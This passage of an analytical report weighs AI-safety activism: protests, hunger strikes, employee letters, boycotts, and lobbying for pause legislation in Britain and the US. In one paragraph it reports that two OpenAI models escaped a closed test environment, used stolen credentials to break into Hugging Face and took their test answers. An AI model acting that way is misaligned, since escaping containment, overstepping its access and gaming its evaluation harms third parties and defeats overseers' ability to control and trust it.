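A better experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would write equally vivid messages about extinction, jobs and the environment, and add a control group that read nothing about AI. They would give everyone the same chance to ask their legislator for a limit on frontier development, then check months later who was still active. If readers of the environmental message wrote about data centres but wouldn't ask for the limit, the sceptics would be right about local harms. If they asked for the limit more often than readers of the extinction message, campaigners should lead with the environment.

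The experiment would have to be large, because few people write to legislators. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in the share who write, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, more than took part in Social Change Lab's whole trial. They would need a separate study to measure the effect on legislators. A campaign group could, for example, randomly choose which offices hear about extinction and which hear about jobs, then compare the legislators' statements and votes.

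## Marches, walkouts and hunger strikes

A march takes up most of a day, so it attracts far fewer people than a petition. PauseAI's largest rally drew about 1,000 people. Organisers hope that even a small march can achieve things a petition can't.

### How a protest might change policy

A protest gives journalists something to report and photograph, which can introduce more people to the idea of a pause. But organisers have little control over how journalists cover it. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Evans (2026) wrote in The Spectator about a London march in a mocking tone.

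Protests can also bring in recruits. Marchers meet organisers and one another, and some go on to work regularly for the group, as happened after the Tea Party rallies. News can recruit many more people, though. In September 2026, tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). The sign-ups followed news of AI agents hacking companies and of Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic. At most about one in 20 of these people could have attended the group's rally that November.

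Politicians may also learn about voters from marches, because people who give up a Saturday for an issue probably care enough to vote on it. A poll about worry can't show that. But Britain has 650 constituencies, so 1,000 marchers from across the country would average about 1.5 in each. Even if every marcher brought in 12.6 extra votes, as Madestam and colleagues estimated for the Tea Party, that would be only about 19 votes per constituency.

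A local group is harder for an MP to ignore. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) reports that 35 people came by coach from north Devon to a London march on 5 December 2026. However, they were campaigning against a planned data centre near Great Torrington, not for a slowdown in AI research.

Disruption puts direct pressure on people by blocking a road or an entrance, and it can get coverage that an orderly march would not. It also carries risks for the protesters. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of StopAI, was in jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises, Goldman reports. A hunger strike disrupts very little and relies on publicity and the conscience of the person it targets.

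PauseAI's leaders say they are trying to influence politicians more than companies, even though they often march past companies' offices. In February 2026 PauseAI described chief executives' support for a pause as a first step towards binding international regulation.

Ministers may respond to warnings about AI without responding to marchers. Foot reports that PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September 2026. The same day, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government should "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of developing AI, referring to insiders rather than protesters. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates the demonstration to the Wednesday, which would mean Haigh spoke before it began.

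### How many people took part

Estimates of the crowd at the London march on 28 February 2026 vary widely. Evans put the opening rally at 100 people. Transformer gives an estimate of 300 at the march's peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. All three figures could be right, because people arrive and leave at different times. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer recalls marching with "thousands" of others, but none of the other estimates supports this. The estimate of 300 is the most useful for comparing marches, because it describes the crowd at one moment.

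The hunger strikes of September 2025 involved only a few people. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and wanted the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind. They wanted its head, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if competitors did the same. He made no such promise. Four months later he said he would be open to a pause, but the timing alone does not show that the strike influenced him.

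Nearly 200 people marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco in March 2026, according to Dada (2026) in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*. Later protests in the city were much smaller. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen people outside a technology conference in September.

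Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October reached 50 US cities and campuses, but KQED found only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI. Dozens of students walked out at SUNY Purchase, a state college near New York City, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If two dozen people had come to each of 50 places, the total would have been 1,200, roughly the size of PauseAI's London rally a month later. Spreading protesters across many places gives local newspapers stories and reaches more members of Congress, but no single crowd looks impressive.

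PauseAI UK marched from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS, and Mills both put attendance at about 1,000. Neither gives a source for the figure, so it may have come from the organisers. Two weeks later, hundreds of people followed the same route with Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for regulation and democratic oversight, not a pause.

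| Date | Place | Main demand | Attendance | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | San Francisco and London | That Anthropic stop racing; that Google DeepMind promise a conditional pause | Three hunger strikers | Goldman for San Francisco |
| 28 February 2026 | London | That chief executives support a pause | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug for the 500 |
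| March 2026 | San Francisco | A conditional pause | Nearly 200 | Dada |
| September 2026 | Downing Street, London | Government limits on advanced AI | No published count | None |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | An end to the AI race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | A freeze until there are guardrails | About two dozen outside OpenAI; no national total | KQED |
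| 21 November 2026 | London | A treaty to pause frontier development | About 1,000 | CiudadCCS and Mills; original counter unclear |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Democratic oversight and regulation | Hundreds | Murden and Mills |

### Whether attendance doubles every seven months

PauseAI UK has said that attendance at its protests doubles roughly every seven months. It has also imagined a million people marching on Westminster after an AI disaster, and a prime minister who then agrees to negotiate a pause. If attendance doubles every seven months, then

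*attendance after t months = starting attendance × 2^(t ÷ 7)*

The rally on 21 November came about 8.7 months after the February march. Over that time, the formula predicts growth from 300 people to about 710, or from 500 to about 1,190. The reported 1,000 falls between the two predictions, so the claim may seem to hold. At the formula's rate, a crowd that began at 300 would reach a million around the end of 2032.

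But the two marches can't establish the rate, because it depends heavily on which February figure is used. February's march was also a joint event, so if only half of the 300 people had come for PauseAI, the group's own starting figure would be 150.

| February attendance | Prediction for 21 November | Doubling time if 1,000 came | Date of a million at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | About 360 | 3.2 months | Mid-2029 |
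| 300 | About 710 | 5.0 months | Early 2031 |
| 500 | About 1,190 | 8.7 months | Early 2034 |

Earlier protests don't fit the seven-month rate well either. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told Foot that only two people came to the group's first protest, in 2023. PauseAI did not exist before May of that year, so a crowd that doubled every seven months would have been smaller than 60 people by February 2026. The actual crowd was about five times as large.

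The choice of events also affects the apparent trend. San Francisco's figures, nearly 200 people in March and about two dozen in September, are poor evidence that attendance was halving every two months, because the September rally was on a Thursday morning and had a different setting. London's figures have similar problems. Organisers put more work into some marches than others, and a march with several partners can draw on all of their supporters.

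Miller described growth to Foot as "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI", but also said that everything had suddenly changed the previous week. That sudden change would explain November's turnout at least as well as exponential growth. If a burst of alarming news tripled the crowd, attendance could stay level for a year or fall when coverage declines. A dozen protests with the same organisers, similar publicity and independent counts would test the claim of exponential growth much better, especially if PauseAI published its prediction before each one.

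### What disruptive protest does to public opinion

The best evidence on disruptive protest comes from British climate and animal rights campaigns. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Its members climbed the gantries above the road, often only one or two to a gantry. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had YouGov survey people just before and just after the protests. Of the 1,741 people who answered the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second.

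The Lab was looking for a radical flank effect, in which a radical group changes support for a more moderate group in the same cause. The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, the moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to warm to Friends of the Earth more than others did.

The blockades probably don't explain the whole rise in identification with Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.14 points more identification with Friends of the Earth. If both figures use the original scales, greater awareness accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.08-point rise. The UN climate conference COP27 took place at the same time and may account for much of the rest.

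COP27 could also have made some people more interested in climate change, leading them both to notice Just Stop Oil and to warm to Friends of the Earth. The Lab replies that such people should also have become more supportive of climate policies, and they did not. Support for those policies rose overall, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly less support, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is disappointing for a campaign that wants a law, because the moderate group's greater popularity may not have brought more support for its policies.

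Animal Rising's disruption of the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, had a more clearly mixed outcome. Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that the group appeared in more than 400 articles on the day of the race in April 2023, and its spokespeople were invited to more than 60 interviews. More people signed up to take action, and donations rose sharply. People who had heard more about the protest thought more about animal welfare, but they became less likely to agree that society's relationship with animals is broken or that society should change how it uses animals for entertainment.

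The harm was concentrated among people who already had unfavourable views. People with very favourable views moved the other way, but there were too few of them to offset it. This is a difficult trade-off for a small group, because the same protest can bring in activists while making the public less sympathetic. People who heard about the race from The Guardian or from friends were more supportive of Animal Rising than those who heard from the BBC, while ITV's audience was less supportive. Rogers and colleagues adjusted for political leanings, but people who choose different news sources probably differ in other ways too.

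A later randomised trial avoids some of these problems. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports its preliminary results. The trial used 100 news articles about disruptive environmental protests in Britain, chosen at random from two years of mainstream coverage, with widely read articles more likely to be picked. It compared 2,573 people who had just read one article with 649 who had read none.

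| Measure | Without an article | Reported change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top national problem | 13% | Up 13 points |
| Supported three environmental policies on average | 47% | Up 3 points |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | Down 5 points |

The first result is large but not surprising, because readers answered straight after seeing an article about the environment, and an article about melting glaciers might have had the same effect. The 3-point gain in policy support is less certain. A simple comparison between groups of this size has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the finding presumably relies on a more sensitive analysis. Reading about protests had no measurable effect on concern about climate change or on what people intended to do.

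Vandeweerdt leans towards thinking the activism did more good than harm, because policy support matters more than whether people call themselves environmentalists. Six of 12 colleagues leaned the same way, one disagreed and five thought it was too uncertain to judge. The trial can't show how the effects of many articles add up. A second article might repeat the effect of the first, or readers might have forgotten both by the following week.

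### Whether a radical flank would help AI campaigns

Other research is mixed on whether radical tactics help a movement. Social Change Lab cites Herbert Haines, who found that the more radical black organisations of the 1960s led white donors to give more to moderate ones. It also cites experiments by Simpson and colleagues (2022), in which radical tactics increased support for moderate groups because people identified more with the moderates. But Feinberg and colleagues (2019) found that extreme protest can put people off a whole movement, and Wasow's work on violent protest in the 1960s also suggests that such tactics can backfire.

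A radical group seems most likely to help when people can easily tell it apart from a moderate one. More than 90% of the M25 respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and about half already supported Friends of the Earth. The survey asked about the two groups together, which may have made the contrast clearer than it is in everyday life. Few people know the difference between PauseAI and StopAI. Their names are similar, StopAI's founders came from PauseAI, and journalists write about them together. If StopAI blocks a road, some people will probably blame PauseAI.

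It is also unclear which AI group would be the moderate one. PauseAI obeys the law but wants to halt frontier development worldwide, so it could be the radical flank for people who want safety tests and legal liability. Disruption might then make those rules more popular without making a pause more likely. Many people have hardly thought about slowing AI, while most Britons had firm views on climate change by 2022, so a dramatic protest could move opinion on AI further than the M25 blockades moved opinion on climate, in either direction.

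Social Change Lab could fairly easily repeat its M25 survey for AI if it had advance notice of a disruptive protest and added a separate question about each group's demands. But most AI protests so far have been so small and orderly that a national survey probably wouldn't detect any effect. The February march briefly held up traffic near King's Cross, and police reported no arrests by mid-afternoon on 5 December.

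### Violence and the movement's response

On 10 April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Goldman reports that the suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

He had joined PauseAI's public server on the chat service Discord two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, said her organisation used different channels and vetted its volunteers. StopAI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and stopped posting several months before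 the attack.

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, who had founded StopAI with Reichstadter, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another StopAI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April. StopAI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

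Critics think the movement's message is part of the problem. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the AI Panic newsletter, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. This makes some sense, since a person who expects everyone to die soon may think almost anything is justified. But the same argument would apply to the company executives and scientists who have publicly warned of extinction, and it doesn't show that the warnings are false.

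Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring their concerns could cause more resentment and, at the margins, more violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, argued that peaceful organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Weiss-Blatt and Sizemore could both be right about different people. Two incidents are far too few to tell whether campaigns prevent more violence than they inspire.

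Nobody appears to have published a survey that measured opinion of AI campaigns just before and just after the attack. PauseAI's November rally was about three times the size of the February march, so the attack did not stop the group from growing, but the rally might have been larger without it. Support among people who don't march could still have fallen. Researchers could plan surveys around the M25 blockades because they knew when the blockades would begin, but they can't do this for an attack. To measure the effect of another one, they would need to be polling the public regularly about PauseAI and its demands already.

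## Pressure on AI companies from employees and outsiders

AI companies can slow down or publish safety tests without waiting for a law, so some campaigns try to influence them directly. Employees have the most leverage, partly because few people can do their jobs. If ten engineers who train frontier models resign over safety, their employer may need months to replace them, and a rival could hire them within a week. Employees also know what their company is building, and can tell regulators or journalists things that no outsider knows.

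Outsiders have to threaten something a company values, such as its reputation, customers, ability to hire or share price. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies soon become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some applicants may praise such practices mainly to get a job at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

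Competition limits what this pressure can achieve. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company two months ahead of its nearest rival could stop for six weeks and keep a small lead, but the six-month halt demanded in 2023 would put it four months behind. Publishing a safety report or dropping a small contract would weaken its position much less, so campaigners will probably win such concessions more often than slower training.

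### Project Maven and what came after it

In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Her remark is good evidence that the protest influenced the decision, because she was explaining the decision in private.

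The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, less than 0.01% of Google's annual revenue, so the company gave up little immediate income to keep its engineers. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, argues that victories by tech workers have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more against activists and some sign contracts that bar them from cancelling because of pressure from workers. Google fired dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

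Abdalla searched US newspapers for reports of worker activism at Google and Microsoft and found 153 actions. Leaks to the media and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22%, and lawsuits made up 16%. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s. The later decline fits the argument about retaliation, but newspapers may also have covered activism less. The figures don't measure how often workers won, so the claim that winning has become harder rests mainly on examples.

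Military contracts caused another dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let it use Anthropic's models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse the same uses, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. After a public backlash, it added wording to the deal against domestic surveillance of Americans, a smaller concession than Google's in 2018.

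### Retaliation against critics

In June 2024 thirteen people, most of them former OpenAI employees, published an open letter about retaliation against people who speak out on AI safety. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports their complaint that companies stifle criticism and oversight. The signatories called for a "right to warn", under which companies would stop using contracts to forbid criticism about risks and would let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators. If that failed, employees could go public without punishment.

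In May, before the letter came out, OpenAI began releasing departing employees from promises not to criticise the company, after journalists revealed that those who refused to sign could lose their shares. The letter can't have caused that concession, though some of the people behind the letter had helped expose the contracts.

Outside critics can face retaliation too. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits, including the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, and Encode, which had campaigned for a California AI safety law. OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, said it wanted to find out whether he was behind its critics. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the company had also demanded his private messages about the law. Answering a subpoena can use up much of a small group's money and time.

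Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected publicly to the subpoenas and said he might be risking his career. He later signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

### What the employees asked for in *Pacing the Frontier*

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a serious security breach by its own models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two of them broke out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

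A week later, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Their number has since reached 1,386. They want Washington to help develop tools that would "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request is limited to AI systems that do AI research.

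Organisers of a letter like this must have begun work before the breach became public, so the breach can't have prompted the letter, though it may have led some people to sign it.

Many signers did not want to stop AI development now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Dean Ball, who had complained that the Statement on Superintelligence came without a plan, was by then at OpenAI. He signed because he thinks the world needs a plan for slowing down, although he doesn't know whether it will ever have to use one. A colleague who goes by viemccoy signed but opposed a halt. Others went further. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

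Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the organisers brought these people together by separating preparation from action and by writing "pace" where earlier campaigners wrote "pause". Nate Soares found the result too soft, complaining that readers would take a phrase like "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while some signers meant the end of humanity. The 2023 pause letter had the same difficulty, as its signers often disagreed with its text, but this time the organisers chose wording that people with different fears could honestly sign.

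About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces. The percentages are approximate because the count uses workforce sizes from LinkedIn. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed or may never have been asked.

The 2026 signers asked the government to act, whereas the Maven protesters had asked their employer to give something up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 request, which required nothing of them at the time. One signer, Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman, also hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

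### Pressure from outside

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international promise on AI safety. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety testing. PauseAI UK organised the parliamentarians' letter to Demis Hassabis, and its members emailed their own MPs to ask them to sign. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

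The campaign's one clear result was getting Google to disclose whether it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier systems. Google had previously avoided the question. When a journalist asked again about the letter, the company said it had given the institute the model only after releasing it to the public. In November, Google said it had given the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3. The letter may have contributed to this change, but Google already had a reason to improve because it had promised governments in 2024 that it would be open about its testing.

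Campaigners have had less success getting chief executives to promise a conditional pause. Hassabis said he was open to the idea, but no major laboratory has made the promise in the form Stop the AI Race wants. In November 2026 Amodei called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That commitment depends on Anthropic's own judgement, so competitors can't trigger it by stopping.

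Boycotts put pressure on a company through its customers. QuitGPT, which began in early 2026, urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first because of a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It gained support after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI amended the deal within days, but it was also under pressure from its employees and the press, so it is unclear how much the boycott contributed.

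If 100,000 people cancelled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year, less than a quarter of 1% of the more than $10 billion it took in during 2025. The boycott could still hurt OpenAI by putting off new customers or recruits. But it is a poor way to slow AI, because many of the people who leave ChatGPT will pay another frontier company instead.

Campaigners also challenged Anthropic's reputation for safety. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety also timed an announcement to the share sale.

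The signers have little else in common. They include Soares, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent supporter of faster AI development. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) also names Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Several signers run their own AI businesses and could gain if Anthropic lost customers, so the breadth of the coalition doesn't show that everyone in it wants AI to slow down.

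Anthropic replied that it was trying to make companies compete on safety, and the share sale went ahead. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters that day, and that Anthropic finished its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion. Its value then fell closer to $1 trillion. Shares in other AI companies were also falling, so the drop is weak evidence of what investors thought of the statement.

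### How Anthropic's position changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It would no longer commit to stopping alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that such a commitment made little sense while competitors carried on.

On 4 June Anthropic called for a way for every leading laboratory to pause AI development. Axios describes it as the first frontier company to do so explicitly. By then Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its successors without much human oversight. The call is compatible with Anthropic's position in February, because a company that refuses to pause alone can still want a way for all of them to pause.

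OpenAI's disclosure and the employees' statement followed in July. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that they admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry control the pace together, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Anthropic acted on the first proposal by promising outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

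The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei that same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). They risked little by agreeing, since nobody had yet set a limit for them to obey. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, contained more definite steps. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay is at least six weeks. Amodei may extend it if safety and security work falls short, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving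 its models to safety work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Its model assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so researchers can keep testing better methods, use them when the training run begins, and recover most of the lost time (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

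The estimate depends on a model of how AI research speeds up once AI does more of it, and nobody has been able to check such a model against events. The forecasters think two to three days is slightly too low. The estimate would also understate the safety benefit if Anthropic's staff used the six weeks to prevent the theft of its AI models, since that benefit doesn't depend on when the next model arrives.

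The waiting periods should do more, because they apply to every new model.

| Measure | What the estimate assumes | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Continues throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

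*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day one by 126. Companies can keep using their previous model for research while they wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

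Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait per model generation is hopelessly inadequate. Even if Anthropic needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei calls the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial". It may be for a company whose rivals are a few months behind, but such a delay can still give everyone else very little extra time.

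### Why Anthropic slowed down

The best evidence that an incident caused a change comes from September. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) identifies two developments that changed Amodei's mind: AI systems were helping to build better ones across the industry, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei also dismissed the 2023 pause letter as premature, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's response to the breach is even clearer evidence, because it shut down the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it, although no campaign had asked for that.

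A safety or security incident is a weaker explanation for the training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no such incident prompted it. He might mean only that nothing had gone wrong at Anthropic. The July breach could have made the company raise its standards even if it did not trigger this decision.

Anthropic probably took these voluntary steps partly because it expected regulation. In June the US government had forced its best models off the market for 20 days, which gave the company good reason to prefer predictable rules. Anthropic was also circulating a draft federal bill. Amodei presents the voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants in law, and the 14-day wait is a shorter version of the one he proposes. His account is moderate evidence that expected regulation mattered, since it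 explains the form of the measures as well as their timing.

Self-interest could also explain these events, though it could explain almost anything a company does. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its share sale days before it called for a pause mechanism in June. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price in late November, then rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have liked the news, but a company can't count on that when it postpones its next product. A speed limit on all companies would also help whichever one was ahead, and Anthropic was among the leaders.

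One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that employees would expose such a trick. The transfer of 100 staff is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule.

Campaign pressure is the explanation with the least direct evidence. Amodei signed the employees' statement himself, so his call for a slowdown 46 days later may reflect views he already held. The critics' statement in November threatened the reputation Anthropic relies on to attract recruits and investors, and the company announced the delay 12 days later. But Anthropic had planned to start the training run in November and may have postponed it before the statement appeared.

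A chief executive also has reasons not to credit protesters, and the pressure could have come through Anthropic's own staff. Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in September, the month of Amodei's first essay. The campaigners would have a much stronger case than the dates give them if there were evidence that other researchers had threatened to follow him, or that managers had discussed the risk of more resignations before they postponed the training run.

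## Lobbying legislators and governments for limits on AI

Campaigners who want every frontier company to slow down at once lobby legislators, because a company can ignore a rival's promise to slow down but can't lawfully ignore a statute. They usually begin with private briefings, while constituents write and call to show that voters care. Legislators who agree may sign a public pledge, which makes it embarrassing to back out. One of them then has to sponsor a bill or an amendment, often with text that the campaign's lawyers drafted. Committees and ministers rewrite it, both houses vote, and a governor, president or monarch signs it. Officials then need staff, money and legal powers to enforce it, and opponents can stop the proposal by winning at any one of these steps.

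### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI started approaching UK parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. By 5 May 2026, its team of about three full-time UK advisers had held more than 160 meetings and 125 politicians had signed its statement, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of the signers, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the unelected House of Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

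Emails from constituents were much less effective than meetings. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. The emails may also have made some politicians more willing to meet, an effect not counted in this estimate.

ControlAI's pledge, the *Campaign Statement*, is fairly mild. It warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise before it won the 2024 election, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party's policy. The statement doesn't mention a pause or a ban, so a signature is not evidence of support for either.

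lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest and cheapest. The assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, as they disclose, and it looks less remarkable if one counts only MPs. ControlAI recruited about 46 of them in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited 192 in about five and a half years, which is also 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, got 87 in a year. Still, both of those campaigns were about issues that MPs already knew well, and few had thought about superintelligence.

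ControlAI compares less well with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which ended in a law. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the campaign began in 2005, and Parliament passed the bill in 2008. ControlAI has been lobbying for two years without getting a government bill. But Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs.

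The Labour MP Alex Sobel became ControlAI's main sponsor in Parliament. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, drafted with ControlAI's input. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Amending a government bill is a sensible tactic for a small group, because ministers will find time in Parliament for their own bill.

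In September Sobel introduced a separate bill that ControlAI had written. It would ban the development of superintelligence, restrict work leading up to it, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The procedure he used gives a backbench MP a short speech but no government time, and bills introduced this way very rarely become law.

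More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures.

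### What the British government did

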